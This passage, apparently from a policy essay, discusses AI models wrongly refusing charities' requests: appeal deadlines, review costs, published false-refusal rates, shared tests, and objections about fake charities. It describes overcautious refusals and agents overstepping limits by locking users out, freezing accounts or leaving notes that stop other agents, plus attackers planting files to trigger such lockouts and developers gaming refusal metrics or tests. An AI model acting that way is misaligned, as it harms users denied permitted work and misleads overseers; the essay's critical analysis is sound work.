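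Appeals exist mainly for account bans. Anthropic also has a narrower process for blocked requests. In an email to a member of its cybersecurity scheme, Anthropic (2026) offered a form for reporting a suspected false positive and said its staff would review the specific block. A charity needs the same opportunity when a model refuses to help with a fundraising letter, and it needs an answer while the letter is still useful.

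A developer could promise to have a second model review a refused request within an hour. If that model also refused, a person could decide within one working day when someone's health or pay was at stake, and within a week otherwise. These deadlines are a proposal, and no trial has shown how well they would work.

Anthropic's figures on appeals against bans give a rough idea of what reviewing appeals would cost. The company received 398,000 in the first half of 2026, or about 2,200 a day. If each took ten minutes, it would need about 46 people working eight-hour shifts every day. A large developer could afford this, but the work can grow quickly. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 and almost eight times as many in the next six months, and in both periods it received between three and four appeals for every 100 bans. There could be far more appeals against single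 refusals, so a model would have to handle most of them first.

Spammers could flood the system, and anyone could claim that a request was urgent. The developer could limit how many urgent reviews each account gets and give more to groups that an umbrella body has vouched for. Unverified groups should still get some urgent reviews, because those without documents may have nobody else to ask.

### Published rates and shared tests

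Every six months, Anthropic publishes how many accounts it has banned and how many appeals it has received, but it doesn't break these totals down by country or language, and the same page has no false refusal rates. EU law also requires it to report on moderation and complaints for some features of its Claude service. Developers could add false refusal rates for each region and major language, based on samples labelled by independent reviewers.

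Such a table would let a charity working in Arabic see whether the model served it worse than a charity working in English. The labelling would cost money, and reviewers would have to protect donors' and patients' privacy. A developer could make its refusal rate look better by replacing refusals with vague answers, so the count should include both.

Harmful compliance rates are riskier to publish than the matching false refusal rates. If a table showed the language in which a model most often helped terrorists, they would know which language to use. The developer could give those figures to an auditor first and publish them after fixing the worst gaps. False refusal rates carry some risk too, since a very low rate could hint at a weak filter.

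Aid organisations should help write the tests behind these figures, using matched pairs and harmful controls. They know what real appeals and supplier contracts look like, but they have little spare time, so developers should pay them. Testers should keep some requests secret, because a developer that trained its model on the whole test could score very well without improving much on new requests.

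Developers should run the tests before each release, since an update can make a model better in one respect and worse in another, as happened with Sonnet 5 on cybersecurity. It is too early to know whether publishing the results would reduce wrongful refusals, but charities would at least not have to raise money for their own survey before officials took their complaint seriously, as they had to with American banks.

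### When an agent refuses

Refusals can do more damage when an AI agent has access to a charity's files and accounts. *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* (hadad, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an agent that refuses a task should stop and tell the user, not act against them. Its examples of what to avoid include an agent that locked someone out of their own system and agents that leave notes to stop other agents from completing the task. Banning an account or contacting the authorities should be the company's decision, not the agent's.

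Suppose a charity's AI agent is paying a fuel supplier in Yemen and finds an invoice that mentions a listed group. The agent should hold that payment, tell the charity why, and let other payments continue. If it froze the charity's whole account, nurses at a clinic might go unpaid because of one doubtful invoice.

An outsider could exploit an agent that took such measures. As hadad points out, an attacker would only have to make the user look guilty, for instance by planting a file or sending a carefully written email. A rival could send a relief group a fake invoice that leads the group's own agent to shut the group down. Real criminals could protect themselves by running the agent in an isolated system where it has nothing to lock.

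One objection is that telling a terrorist financier about the held payment gives them time to move the money. This is a good reason for the developer to have trained staff review serious cases quickly, and perhaps to delay the detailed explanation. The agent still shouldn't decide alone, because it may have seen only one document. The post relies on argument and examples, without measuring how often agents decide alone, and it allows for exceptions in very extreme cases.

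### Fake charities and other objections

A fake charity can copy a real charity's name, describe a real hospital and answer all three questions convincingly, so the sample rule would let some fakes through. No rule about wording can separate fake charities from real ones, because both can use the same words.

A developer can limit what a fake charity gains by having the model write appeals that send donors to a real charity's official page, since an impostor earns nothing from them. If an appeal would send donors anywhere else, the model has a reason to check further. A front with its own website and registration could pass that check, and stopping it would depend on banks and investigators, who can see where the money goes.

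The safe-completion results partly support this reply. In the controlled comparison, judging the answer's content instead of the user's intent made the model safer on ambiguous requests, where honest and dishonest users sound alike. But most of those requests were dangerous because of technical details that the model could leave out. A fundraising letter has no such details, so the result may not apply to it.

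Explanations can also help abusers. A fraudster who learns that a request was refused because the money was going to a personal account can invent an organisation and try again. The model can reduce this risk by naming the missing fact without revealing what its classifier detects or the threshold for refusal. Some evidence suggests that explanations needn't make answers more dangerous. Reviewers rated OpenAI's safe-completion model, which gave reasons and alternatives, at least as safe as the model that simply refused. However, they judged single replies, not what a determined user could learn from twenty refusals in a row.

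Exemptions can also be abused. A front could claim that a humanitarian licence covers its payments, or a verified charity could sell access to its account. A model can compare a claimed licence with the published terms, and a developer can watch for sudden changes in how an account is used. Both checks are sensible but untested for charities. Anthropic's description of its cybersecurity scheme, the closest working example, gives no figures for misuse by approved members, so it doesn't show how well verification keeps impostors out.
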